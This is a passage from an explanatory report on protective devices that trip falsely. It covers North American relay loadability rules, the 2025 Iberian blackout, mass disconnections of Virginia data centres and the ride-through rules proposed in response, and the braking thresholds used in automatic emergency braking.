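Engineers had known about this kind of false trip for decades. On 9 November 1965 a backup relay in Ontario opened one of five lines to Toronto because the load had exceeded the relay's setting of 375 megawatts. The other four lines tripped within 2.5 seconds, and the resulting blackout affected 30 million people. The operators had not known the relay's setting, just as Optus's managers had not known about the failsafe in their routers. By 2003 many regions of North America had stopped using zone 3 relays on lines of 230 kilovolts and above. But compliance with NERC's rules was voluntary, and Ohio and Michigan still had such relays.

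NERC later wrote a rule, *Standard PRC-023-1* (2008), on relay loadability, which is the amount of load a line can carry before its relay trips. NERC's board approved the rule in February 2008. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US transmission grid, approved it in March 2010, according to FERC's *Relay Performance During Stable Power Swings Reliability Standard*.

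The owner must meet one of the standard's thirteen criteria at each end of a circuit. Under the first, the relay must not trip at or below 150 per cent of the line's highest seasonal current rating. The owner has to check this at 85 per cent of normal voltage, with the current lagging the voltage by 30 degrees. The relay must still protect the grid reliably against faults.

Suppose the 345-kilovolt line in the earlier example has a highest rating of 1,667 amperes. The test current is then 2,500 amperes and the test voltage 293 kilovolts, which gives 68 ohms. A relay that trips below 75 ohms at that angle fails the test. Its owner must lower the threshold or reshape the zone to exclude such loads.

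The same calculation suggests that the standard would have kept Sammis-Star in service. With FirstEnergy's summer rating, the standard would have required a relay to keep the line connected at any reading down to about 51 ohms. The neighbouring utility and the regional coordinators used a lower emergency rating, which gives a limit of about 63 ohms. The estimated reading of 69 ohms is above both limits, so a relay that met the standard should not have tripped, provided that the current lagged by no more than about 30 degrees. The line would still have been overloaded, and someone would have had to cut load to keep the line from sagging into a tree.

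A lower threshold also shortens the relay's reach, so the relay may miss a distant fault when the equipment nearer to the fault has failed. The owner may then need another form of backup, such as a second relay at the next substation.

The next version, NERC's *Standard PRC-023-2* (2011), covers lines of 200 kilovolts and above and other circuits that regional planners identify as important. Its January 2011 draft gave owners at least 39 months to comply after a planner listed a circuit. The wider coverage helps because lower-voltage lines also tripped in the 2003 cascade. However, the loadability test deals with steady overloads, not surges like the one that crossed New York. When FERC approved the first version, it therefore told NERC to write a separate standard for relays that trip during power swings that the grid can recover from.

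Evidence of the standard's effect is mostly indirect. It includes the calculation for Sammis-Star and the 138-kilovolt line that carried a severe overload for 20 minutes. Consumers Power, a Michigan utility, acted without waiting for the standard. It maintained the lines with the far-reaching zone 2 relays for their owner, the Michigan Electric Transmission Company, and after the blackout it lowered the relays' threshold from 88 to 55 ohms.

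Using recordings of later overloads to calculate which lines would have tripped under the old settings would be a more direct check than comparing blackouts before and after 2010. That comparison would be weak evidence because large cascades are rare and compliance with US reliability rules became mandatory in the same period.

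## Generators that disconnected to protect themselves: Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12.33 pm on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their electricity after the voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high. Protective functions disconnected wind and solar plants because of the high voltage, and each disconnection raised the voltage further, whereas low voltage had helped to make relays disconnect power lines in the North American blackout of 2003. The Spanish and Portuguese blackout was the first of its kind in Europe and the most severe there in more than 20 years, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Portugal had its full supply back after about 12 hours and Spain after about 16. Candle fires, generator fumes and similar accidents during the blackout may have killed eight people.

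### Reactive power and voltage

A coil, such as a motor winding, stores energy in a magnetic field and returns it to the grid twice in every cycle of the alternating current. A capacitor does the same with an electric field, but it takes energy in while the coil gives it back. Engineers call this back-and-forth flow reactive power and measure it in megavars (Mvar). By convention, coils absorb reactive power and capacitors produce it, as Bialek explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2026), a paper for non-specialists.

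Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Operators have to balance absorption and production within each region, because reactive power can't travel far without large voltage differences along the way. A plant in northern Spain can therefore do little to lower high voltage in the south.

A power line both produces and absorbs reactive power. It produces a nearly constant amount because its wires act as a capacitor. It also acts as a coil, and the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. Suppose a heavily loaded long line produces 60 Mvar and absorbs 80, a net absorption of 20. If the current halves, absorption falls to a quarter, 20 Mvar, and the line produces a net 40. Lightly loaded lines therefore raise the voltage. Some operators switch lines off at night so that the remaining ones carry more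 current.

Operators can also lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils. In a conventional power station, an automatic regulator continuously adjusts how much reactive power the generator absorbs or produces. Solar plants and most wind farms connect to the grid through inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current. Inverters can adjust reactive power too, but the Spanish grid did not use them for this.

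### How one disconnection leads to the next

Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that they absorbed reactive power in a constant proportion to their output. If a plant's output is P and its power factor is pf, the reactive power is

Q = P × √(1/pf² − 1)

A plant that supplies 355 megawatts while absorbing reactive power at a power factor of 0.98 would absorb about 72 Mvar. If its protection disconnects it because the voltage is too high, that absorption stops at once. The lines that carried its power are also more lightly loaded, so they absorb less reactive power. Both effects raise the voltage, and a neighbouring plant with a slightly higher threshold may trip next.

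*The Iberian Blackout* (2025), a research paper, describes the disconnections as positive feedback. A plant that disconnects protects its own equipment but moves the grid's voltage further from normal, unlike a thermostat, which corrects the temperature.

### From oscillations to blackout

At midday, wind and solar plants were producing about 70 per cent of Spain's electricity, mostly in the south-west, where few conventional plants were running to control the voltage. In the half hour before the blackout, power, voltage and frequency on the grid swung rhythmically on two occasions. Bialek attributes the first episode, which began at 12.03 pm, to the controls of a renewable plant. In the second, which began at 12.19 pm, generators in Spain and Portugal swung in opposition to those in eastern Europe, a pattern that engineers knew well.

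Red Eléctrica (REE), the company that runs Spain's transmission grid, damped the swings by reconnecting ten lines and reducing exports to France. These measures raised the voltage because they left many lines more lightly loaded. Operators also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage dipped during the swings. By 12.32 pm the swings had stopped and the voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid was below 420 kilovolts, well within Spain's limit of 435.

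Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. At a power factor of 0.98, this alone would have removed about 100 Mvar of absorption before any large plant tripped. Smaller wind and solar plants lost another 208 megawatts, and the net demand of local grids rose by about 317 megawatts. The major disconnections followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 megawatts of wind and solar generation |
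| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Protection has now opened all the alternating-current lines to Morocco and France |

Generators on a shared grid normally turn in step. When those in Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe, relays opened the lines to France and kept the disturbance from spreading. A direct-current line was the last link to open, at 12:33:24. It had kept sending power to France while Spain was running short, because operators had set it to a constant flow to damp the earlier swings.

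### Trips at a normal grid voltage

When the Granada transformer tripped, the 400-kilovolt grid beside it was at 417.9 kilovolts, according to *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, Modern Power Systems' account of the panel's interim report. This was below Spain's limit and also below Portugal's lower limit of 420 kilovolts. But the transformer's protection measured the voltage on its other side, in a 220-kilovolt network that collected power from several plants.

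The voltages on the two sides of a transformer do not always rise and fall together. The transformer's ratio can be adjusted, but the mechanism moves slowly to limit wear. Reactive power in the plants' own network also affects the voltage on their side. An operator watching the 400-kilovolt grid could therefore see an acceptable reading while a plant's protection measured a dangerous one.

A similar incident had occurred that morning. Shortly after 11 am, the voltage at some substations rose by about 30 kilovolts, and railway transformers at two substations near Zaragoza tripped although the transmission grid was within its limits. REE inferred that their owner had not adjusted the transformers' ratio quickly enough. The trips had no major consequences. Investigating them immediately might have drawn attention to the gap between the two voltages, but there would have been little time to correct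 it elsewhere in the 90 minutes before the blackout.

Some of the later disconnections were probably false trips. The panel found that many protection settings differed from the applicable requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Power Magazine, citing the full text of the panel's report, said that some plants had thresholds below the voltage they were supposed to withstand, and some disconnected instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass. European rules had long required plants to stay connected, which engineers call ride-through, when a short circuit makes the voltage drop, but researchers had paid much less attention to high voltage, according to Bialek.

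The exact number of false trips is unknown because the panel could not find the cause of most of the disconnections at 12:33:17. The plants' owners said they had no recordings of the faults. Some of the data also lacked accurate time stamps, so the order of events in the final seconds is uncertain, according to passages quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026). Investigators of the 2003 blackout also lacked information from generators.

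From 12:33:18 the voltage in southern Spain rose sharply, probably enough to endanger equipment. Plants that disconnected at that point protected themselves correctly, but their disconnection completed the collapse. The voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above nominal for only 16 seconds. ENTSO-E's incident scale does not count this as a voltage violation, because the excess must last more than 30 seconds, according to an extract from the final report in a blog post, *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

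### Why nothing held the voltage down

Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt grids between 380 and 420 kilovolts, but Spain sometimes allowed up to 435. Its power plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service. The grid could therefore be within its limit while some plants were about to disconnect. With a limit of 420, the same plants would have had a margin of 15 or 20 kilovolts.

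The narrow margin does not explain the Granada trip, which happened below 420 kilovolts. It may have mattered more near Badajoz, where the grid was at 435.4 kilovolts when the first plants there disconnected, although the loss of those plants may already have affected that reading.

The fixed power factor made the voltage problem worse. A plant with voltage control absorbs more reactive power when the voltage rises, but the amount a Spanish renewable plant absorbed followed its output rather than the voltage, so it fell when output fell. Some plants could also change their output very fast, and the panel compared the effect on voltage to that of switching a piece of grid equipment on or off.

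The plants' owners were following Spanish rules. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the electricity industry, noted that Spain had long required renewable plants to be able to control voltage but had not used this ability. In Portugal, wind and solar plants above 1 megawatt do help control the voltage, and no Portuguese plant tripped before 12:33:18.

Bialek uses this comparison to argue that renewable energy did not in itself cause the blackout, and that Spain had added it without adapting how it controlled the grid. The comparison supports his argument but does not prove it, because Portugal also had a lower voltage limit.

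Conventional plants contributed less to voltage control than Red Eléctrica had planned. Ten were available, fewer than usual, because a fire had disabled one plant and its replacement did not connect in time. Spanish rules required each plant's reactive power to match a reference value at least 75 per cent of the time. Several large generators fell short and faced no financial penalty. The rules also did not specify how quickly a generator had to respond to a change in voltage. In several cases the settings seemed to be the manufacturer's defaults, like the route limits in Optus's routers.

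The grid also had shunt reactors that could have absorbed more reactive power. At 12.32 pm, about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected. Operators had to decide on each further connection and make it by hand. They had only 22 seconds between the Granada trip and the loss of synchronism. In France, about half of the reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

Rooftop solar panels added a disturbance that operators could not see. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that small systems disconnected as the voltage on the transmission grid rose. Many inverters reacted in the same way, as German engineers had feared would happen with solar inverters that shared a frequency threshold. Homes that lost their solar power drew more from the transmission grid. More of the power from large plants was then used nearby, so some long-distance lines carried less power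 and absorbed less reactive power.

The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the resistance of heavy rotating generators to changes in speed, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. Weak voltage control is therefore the best-supported explanation, although the missing records limit how precisely anyone can reconstruct the sequence.

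### Load shedding for the wrong danger

Spain and Portugal had automatic load shedding, which disconnects some customers when the frequency falls. This works well when a large power station fails, because cutting demand brings it back into balance with generation.

On 28 April the schemes started between 12:33:19 and 12:33:22 and worked as designed. But they reacted to frequency, and the voltage had been rising for more than a minute before the frequency fell far enough to trigger them. By then, plants were disconnecting faster than the schemes could reduce demand.

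Bialek reports that cutting off customers, known as load shedding, also made the overvoltage worse. Suppose a scheme disconnects towns and factories that use 1,000 megawatts and absorb 200 Mvar. The shortage of generation shrinks by 1,000 megawatts, but the grid loses 200 Mvar of absorption, and the lines that supplied those customers become more lightly loaded. Bialek adds that, according to the later investigation, blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

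Load shedding can also cut off useful generation, because disconnecting a district disconnects its rooftop solar panels too. A scheme against high voltage would have to begin with different actions, such as connecting reactors or making inverters absorb more reactive power. It would also have to act before the first plants reached their disconnection thresholds.

### The dispute over responsibility

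The panel left it to the national authorities to assign liability. Damian Cortinas, the president of ENTSO-E's board, said there was "no single cause" (Euronews, 2026). Experts from grid operators unaffected by the blackout led the panel. ENTSO-E's list of members includes one representative of Red Eléctrica and three of the Spanish regulator, the CNMC, but none from the generating companies.

Red Eléctrica (2025) blamed generators. It said its own reactors and capacitors had operated correctly but could not replace the continuous voltage control that certain plants were required to provide. It also considered some of the disconnections improper.

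The generating companies blamed Red Eléctrica. Their association, aelēc, commissioned a report from the consultancy Compass Lexecon and the research institute INESC TEC, which found that Spain had too little capacity to absorb reactive power and that Red Eléctrica had managed the grid poorly. Jorge Antonio González Sánchez, an energy analyst quoted by Strategic Energy, said that 4,900 Mvar of absorption was available that day, out of a total capacity of 13,000 Mvar.

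The two accounts are compatible. Red Eléctrica decided how many conventional plants would run for voltage control, and some of the plants it chose then absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Each side stressed the other's failure, and both faced possible fines and damages.

Spain's government rejected claims that its reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close nuclear plants had made the grid vulnerable. The Senate, where the opposition had a majority, concluded that Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, had directly caused the blackout through a known structural weakness. The state controls Redeia with a 20 per cent stake, so the government also had an interest in who was blamed. Redeia's president, Beatriz Corredor, denied responsibility. She first blamed the regulator for the delay in new rules on renewables and later pointed to a solar plant, according to El Español's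 *Beatriz Corredor, contra las cuerdas* (2026).

In March 2026 the CNMC concluded that existing rules and tools could have prevented the blackout. In April it opened a case against Red Eléctrica for a suspected "very serious" infringement in planning the mix of generation for the day of the blackout, with a possible fine of up to 60 million euros. It opened another 19 cases for suspected "serious" infringements at plants owned by Iberdrola, Endesa, Naturgy, Repsol and a fifth company. According to Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica por infracción "muy grave"* (2026), the CNMC said it was not attributing the blackout to any company by opening the cases. Some of the suspected breaches had lasted for long periods, so a company could have broken the rules without causing the blackout.

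The number of cases later grew to about fifty. The CNMC expected to close them in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). By early December 2026 it had calculated the first proposed fines. These were for minor infringements, which carry a maximum fine of 600,000 euros, as Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reported. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) counted only three "very serious" cases, including those against Redeia and Iberdrola.

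### Changes since the blackout

Spain first changed its fixed power factor requirement. On 12 June 2025, less than seven weeks after the blackout, it updated Operating Procedure 7.4, its rule on voltage control, according to Strategic Energy's *ENTSO-E factual report on the Iberian blackout* (2025). In October 2025, Red Eléctrica began authorising renewable plants to control voltage, and further rules followed in 2026.

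The panel also recommends that generators across Europe use voltage control wherever possible and that grid operators automate their shunt reactors. It says Spain should keep its 400-kilovolt grid at or below 420 kilovolts. Grid operators should check the protection settings of power plants, and new technical requirements should make small solar systems stay connected during brief periods of high voltage. Plants should change their output more gradually.

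Two other recommendations are meant to help operators find such faults earlier. Operators should investigate every unexpected generator disconnection in normal conditions, even if it causes no harm, because it may reveal a wrong setting. They should also adapt their emergency schemes to detect rapid changes in voltage as well as frequency.

ENTSO-E considers all these measures technically feasible already, but they are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone adopts them. The panel therefore asked national regulators to check how their rules work in practice and to use financial incentives and penalties.

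Using inverters to control voltage addresses a weakness that helped cause the blackout, but it also gives more influence to controllers whose combined behaviour engineers do not fully understand. The first swings on 28 April came from the controls of a single renewable plant. Bialek warns that researchers understand individual inverters well but not how thousands of them behave on one grid. Red Eléctrica therefore needs to test the new controls together, including on lightly loaded lines and when plants change their output quickly.

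## Data centres that left the grid together: Virginia, 2024 to 2026

In northern Virginia, controllers inside data centres have suddenly removed demand from the grid, whereas the Spanish plants that disconnected in April 2025 removed supply. Three times between July 2024 and July 2026, many data centres there switched to backup power at once without warning the grid's operators. The event on 22 July 2026 involved about 3,800 megawatts, roughly what three or four large nuclear reactors produce. It was the largest such transfer that PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states, had experienced.

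### How a data centre moves to backup power

Computers can lose their work if the power fails for even a fraction of a second, so a data centre puts an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between its computers and the grid. The UPS continuously measures the incoming voltage. When the voltage drops below a threshold, electronic switches connect the computers to a battery in less than one cycle of the alternating current (1/60 of a second in North America). The battery can power the computers through a brief disturbance or until a backup generator starts.

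A short circuit on a distant power line typically lowers the voltage for only milliseconds. Once the voltage recovers, a battery UPS returns the computers to the grid. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes central UPS units of 2 to 5 megawatts and small ones of 3 to 4 kilowatts in individual computer racks. Both kinds work in much the same way.

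Some sites use a diesel rotary UPS instead. A spinning flywheel supplies the computers while a diesel engine starts, and the site then usually runs on diesel until someone transfers it back by hand. A 50-millisecond dip can therefore take such a site off the grid for far longer.

Some data centres also have a controller that counts the dips. After a set number within a set time, typically three within one minute, it moves the site to backup power and keeps it there until someone reconnects it manually. Suppose the voltage dips at 0, 20 and 40 seconds. The computers return to the grid after the first two dips but stay on backup power after the third. If the third dip comes at 70 seconds instead, only two dips fall within the last minute, so the computers return to the grid again. Owners probably use the counter because repeated dips suggest lasting trouble on the grid, and each one drains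 a battery that holds little energy.

### Six dips in 82 seconds

Power lines have an automatic control that can produce several voltage dips in quick succession. Many short circuits are temporary. Lightning, for example, may start an arc that goes out as soon as the relays disconnect the line. The line's reclosing control therefore reconnects it after a pause. If the fault has gone, the line returns to service without an operator's help. If the fault is still there, current rushes into it again, the voltage nearby dips, and the relays disconnect the line once more.

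At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a line from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and left a permanent short circuit. The reclosing control made three attempts at each end of the line. The first attempts at the two ends coincided, so the area had six dips in all, with these times and durations in NERC's review:

| Dip | Seconds after the first dip | Duration | Cause |
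|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 ms | The arrester fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 ms | Both ends reclose |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 ms | One end recloses |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 ms | The other end recloses |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 ms | The first end recloses again |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 ms | The other end recloses again |

The voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal during the dips. The line's protection cleared every fault correctly, and after the sixth the line stayed out of service. By then about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all from data centres, had dropped off the grid. The utility's equipment had not disconnected any of it. About 1,260 megawatts dropped off at the third dip, when a typical counter would have reached its limit, and did not return for hours.

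*Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation (Bauer, 2025), describes the affected demand as about 60 separate data-centre loads at 25 to 30 substations, ranging from 2 to 85 megawatts. An operator would hardly have noticed the loss of just one of them.

NERC attributes most of the loss to the combination of the reclosing control and the counters. Both worked as designed. The reclosing control had to test whether the fault had gone, and the only way to do so risked another voltage dip. The counters responded to real, deep dips.

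Changing either the line's reclosing or the data centres' counters would probably have kept most of the demand on the grid. The dips came in pairs, so if the reclosing had been set to leave more than a minute between pairs, no counter would have recorded three dips in a minute. That delay might, however, keep a line with a temporary fault out of service for longer. A counter that tolerated six dips in 90 seconds would also have kept its site connected. NERC now advises utilities to consider the possible loss of demand when they configure reclosing.

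### The same pattern at more than twice the size

Another event in the same area transferred about 1,500 megawatts on 17 February 2025. The event of July 2026 began with a mechanical failure. One of the two wires that made up a conductor pulled free from its sleeve on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the connection overheat. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presented the findings with Dominion, the local utility, which stressed that its analysis was preliminary. Its timeline includes these events:

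| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | The line trips, recloses immediately and trips again |
| 7:56:25 and 7:56:30 | Each end recloses and trips |
| 7:56:33 | Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts leave the grid |
| 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 | Each end recloses for the last time and trips |
| 7:57:40 | Data centres drawing another 1,099 megawatts leave |

Dominion's protection again worked correctly and cleared each fault in two or three cycles, or 33 to 50 milliseconds. Demand in Dominion's area fell by more than a fifth in about a minute and a half, from 17,448 to 13,579 megawatts. This net drop of 3,869 megawatts is smaller than the sum of the two losses, 4,069 megawatts, possibly because some data centres had returned before others left. Demand across the whole PJM grid fell by 3,779 megawatts.

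Wharton said the likely cause was the data centres' poor tolerance of voltage disturbances. The first loss came just after the third and fourth faults, so the counters may have contributed again, but the preliminary findings do not identify them as a cause.

Brian Starling, who directs Dominion's control centre, attributed the second loss to high voltage caused by the first data centres disconnecting. If he is right, this was a cascade like the one in Spain, but it stopped after one further step. The last two failed reclosing attempts came 10 and 15 seconds before the second loss, so the voltage dips they caused may also have contributed.

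The voltage came down partly because capacitor banks, which raise it, disconnected automatically. Voltage regulators at nearby generators also adjusted reactive power, by 266 megavars in one example, and two large reactors, which lower voltage, were in service within about two and a half minutes of the second loss. The frequency reached 60.092 hertz, above the normal 60. PJM's operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, when NERC allows 30. The data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

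### Why losing demand is dangerous

Generators can't reduce their output instantly, so when demand suddenly disappears, the surplus power speeds them up and the frequency rises. Voltage also rises, as it did on Spain's lightly loaded lines. In 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 107 per cent of normal before operators brought it down by disconnecting capacitor banks.

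These disturbances were mild. Under PJM's proposed rules, a data centre would have to operate normally at up to 61.2 hertz. But engineers have traditionally planned grids to survive the sudden loss of a large generator, and NERC notes that they have not planned for a simultaneous loss of demand on this scale. Generators running at their minimum output cannot reduce it further without shutting down. If the voltage rises far enough, protective equipment may disconnect power stations or more data centres. The same loss would raise the frequency more on a smaller grid, such as the separate one that serves most of Texas.

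A larger event is possible in Virginia. The data centres in Loudoun County have drawn up to 4,248 megawatts, and those in neighbouring Prince William County up to 2,186, although not necessarily at the same time. The two peaks add up to about two-thirds more than the net loss in July 2026.

Data centres can also cause trouble when they reconnect. If 3,000 megawatts of demand came back at once, the surplus would become a shortage, and generators that had just reduced their output would have to raise it again. NERC therefore wants utilities and large customers to agree in advance on how fast the customers may reconnect.

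### Why each owner's setting was reasonable

In POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems at Amazon Web Services, gave his personal view that switching to batteries costs an owner almost nothing, while computers losing power can cost a great deal. Cooling equipment is also sensitive to voltage, and computers can't run for long without cooling. An owner who sets a cautious threshold for switching therefore loses very little, and the building's log will record each transfer as a success.

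From the owners' point of view, the first transfer in 2024 was a correct response, because the voltage had dropped by more than half. Staying off the grid for hours after the voltage had recovered is harder to justify, but it did the owners little harm, because grid operators and power stations had to rebalance the grid.

This caution became a problem when many owners made the same choice. Savalia says companies copied standard designs from one campus to the next, so the sites tended to respond alike. In Northern Virginia the sites were also close together, so one fault could lower the voltage at all of them and trigger a common response.

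PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said after the July 2026 event that data centres were too sensitive to voltage and were disconnecting too early. Savalia disputes this for 2024 and blames a lack of coordination between the utility's reclosing and the owners' counters. The 2024 figures support him, because more than four-fifths of the lost demand disconnected at the third dip. Sensitivity may matter more for the second loss in 2026, if high voltage caused it. The distinction affects the remedy, since a new counter setting would not help a site that disconnects because its upper voltage threshold is too low.

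### Ride-through as a curve

Engineers draw a ride-through requirement as a curve of voltage against time. The deeper the dip, the sooner the site may leave. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), dated 1 September and still open to revision, proposed these minimum times:

| Voltage, as a percentage of normal | The site must stay connected for at least |
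|---|---|
| Above 120 | No minimum |
| Above 110, up to 120 | 1 second |
| 90 to 110 | Indefinitely |
| 80 to just under 90 | 2 seconds |
| 50 to just under 80 | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50 | 0.25 seconds |

The deepest dips of July 2024 took the voltage to 25 per cent of normal, and the longest lasted 66 milliseconds. This rule requires sites to stay connected through a dip that deep for up to 250 milliseconds, so every site it covers would have had to stay connected.

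A site can stay connected at a quarter of the normal voltage without running its computers on that supply. When the voltage is below 50 per cent, the site may cut its draw from the grid as far as it needs to, so a UPS can run the computers from its battery. But within two seconds of the voltage recovering, the site must again draw at least 90 per cent of what it drew before. A battery UPS can meet this requirement if it switches back promptly, but a diesel rotary UPS that someone must transfer by hand is too slow.

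A site could comply with a curve for single dips and still have a counter that disconnects it at the third dip. PJM's draft therefore prohibits schemes that disconnect a site solely because of the number of dips. If the equipment needs such a scheme, the scheme must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds, which would have been just enough to cover the sequence of July 2024.

According to *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026), Dominion requires large loads of this kind to withstand at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each. American Electric Power requires them to withstand at least two consecutive disturbances. A site that disconnects after three dips could meet American Electric Power's requirement and still leave the grid in a repeat of July 2024.

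### Rules in Texas, at PJM and at NERC

Texas acted first, when its utility commission approved a ride-through curve on 9 July 2026. The rule took effect on 1 August. It exempts many older projects, including sites that were operating or had permission to connect by 14 November 2025. The part of the curve for voltage dips to between 50 and 80 per cent applies in full only after 1 January 2028. Like PJM's draft, the Texas rule generally requires power consumption to recover within two seconds. A draft from MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, allows one second.

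PJM's September draft covers sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. It would also apply to existing sites, which is important in Virginia because a rule for new sites alone would leave out almost all of the 3,800 megawatts of July 2026. Existing sites would have until 1 November 2027 or a year after they began operating, whichever was later. PJM could shorten this to 90 days for a site contributing to a cascading loss of demand or another serious risk. PJM (2026) filed its proposal with FERC on 16 November, and the rule still needed federal approval.

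NERC's first standards for data centres deal mainly with information and coordination. The drafts, published for comment in August (NERC, 2026), cover studies and computer models of the sites, operating data and communications, and the coordination of protection and recording of disturbances. Industry voters had passed the standards by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They would apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more, whereas an earlier draft described by Savalia started at 20 megawatts.

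Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November. FERC (2026) had set a deadline of 31 December in an order issued in July, six days before the largest event. Meier (2026) explains in *NERC Computational Load Update for ERCOT LLWG* that NERC expects to add minimum ride-through requirements in 2027 and must send FERC a plan for the next standards by 1 March of that year.

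NERC (2026) prepared an alert, issued in May, that asks grid companies to act on modelling, monitoring and protection before the standards apply. The first standards could help even without a ride-through curve, because planners who know the counters' settings can calculate which reclosing sequences will trigger them.

### Costs and objections

Data-centre owners would pay most of the direct cost of changing their sites. Savalia says some sites need only new settings, while others need new UPS software or a redesign that could take years. Owners would also have to install fault recorders and test their sites by raising and lowering the voltage by 10 per cent with the computers running. He concedes that some existing equipment can't ride through the required disturbances at all. PJM wrote in its draft that it was exploring more flexible deadlines.

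Savalia supports ride-through but asks utilities to publish their reclosing sequences, because an owner can't adapt a counter to a sequence the utility hasn't disclosed. He also objects to the assumptions planners make when they lack data. Under Texas guidance, they should assume that a site they have no data on will disconnect if the voltage stays below 75 per cent for 20 milliseconds, and will not return during the simulation. He calls these assumptions penalising by design. But they give owners a reason to document what their equipment can withstand, because planners will then use the real figures.

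The industry's public dispute with PJM in late 2026 was mainly about a different proposal, to study new power plants, transmission lines and data centres together. This could make data-centre companies pay a larger share of grid costs. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, warned that the combined process could lengthen the wait for a connection, according to *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times* in The Business Times. PJM expects the process to halve the study time to 12 months.

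Companies that supply power equipment have an interest in strict rules. Alan Cooper, the chief executive of one such company, ON.energy, argues in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (2026) that firm requirements protect the grid without slowing construction. He cites the first sites built to the Texas standard, which were about to open in November 2026. Their construction suggests that new sites can meet the standard, but it gives little indication of the cost of modifying old ones. The new sites' performance in a real sequence of dips will be a better test.

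## Cars and trucks that brake for nothing

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a vehicle's brakes when a crash seems imminent and the driver has braked too little or not at all. It prevents many collisions, but it sometimes brakes hard on a clear road. As with the data centres in Virginia, much of the harm from a false trip falls on others, here the people in the vehicle behind. About 90 per cent of new light vehicles made in 2022 had AEB, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 rule in which the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), made the technology compulsory from 2029.

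### How a car estimates the time to a collision

Most AEB systems use a camera, a radar or both. The radar sends out radio waves and calculates an object's distance from the time the echo takes to return, and its closing speed from the shift in the echo's frequency. Radar works in the dark but gives only a coarse picture of an object's height and shape. A camera shows the shape much better, and the car's computer usually recognises vehicles and pedestrians in the image with a neural network trained on labelled pictures. AEB is therefore often a learned controller, which means its behaviour comes at least partly from training on data rather than from hand-written rules.

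Many times a second, the computer matches the objects it has just detected with those from the previous readings. This is called tracking, and it lets the computer discard an object that appears for an instant and vanishes. It then predicts which of the remaining objects lie in the car's path and calculates the time to collision for each:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

If a car is travelling at 100 km/h, 25 metres behind another travelling at 70 km/h, the closing speed is 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, and the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the car in front slows to 40 km/h and the gap shrinks to 20 metres, the time to collision falls to 1.2 seconds.

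The system first warns the driver with a sound and a light. If the driver does nothing, it applies the brakes, and if the driver brakes too gently, it adds force. The time to collision at which it brakes is its threshold. To avoid a crash by braking alone, the threshold has to be at least v / 2a, where v is the closing speed and a is the deceleration. With hard braking of 8 metres per second squared on a dry road, and an obstacle that is standing still, this gives:

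| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Lowest threshold that avoids a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 8 metres | 0.7 seconds |
| 80 km/h | 31 metres | 1.4 seconds |
| 100 km/h | 48 metres | 1.7 seconds |

At higher speeds the controller has to brake earlier and from further away, when the obstacle is still small in the camera's image and the driver can still steer around it. A hard swerve of two metres takes about a second at any speed, so a driver 1.7 seconds from a stopped car at 100 km/h may be about to change lanes safely. A controller that brakes at 1.7 seconds will sometimes interrupt that manoeuvre. If the designer lowers the threshold to 1 second to leave room for steering, the car will hit a stopped vehicle at about 65 km/h whenever the driver has not noticed it. The same overlap between harmless and dangerous readings limits the ground-fault interrupter.

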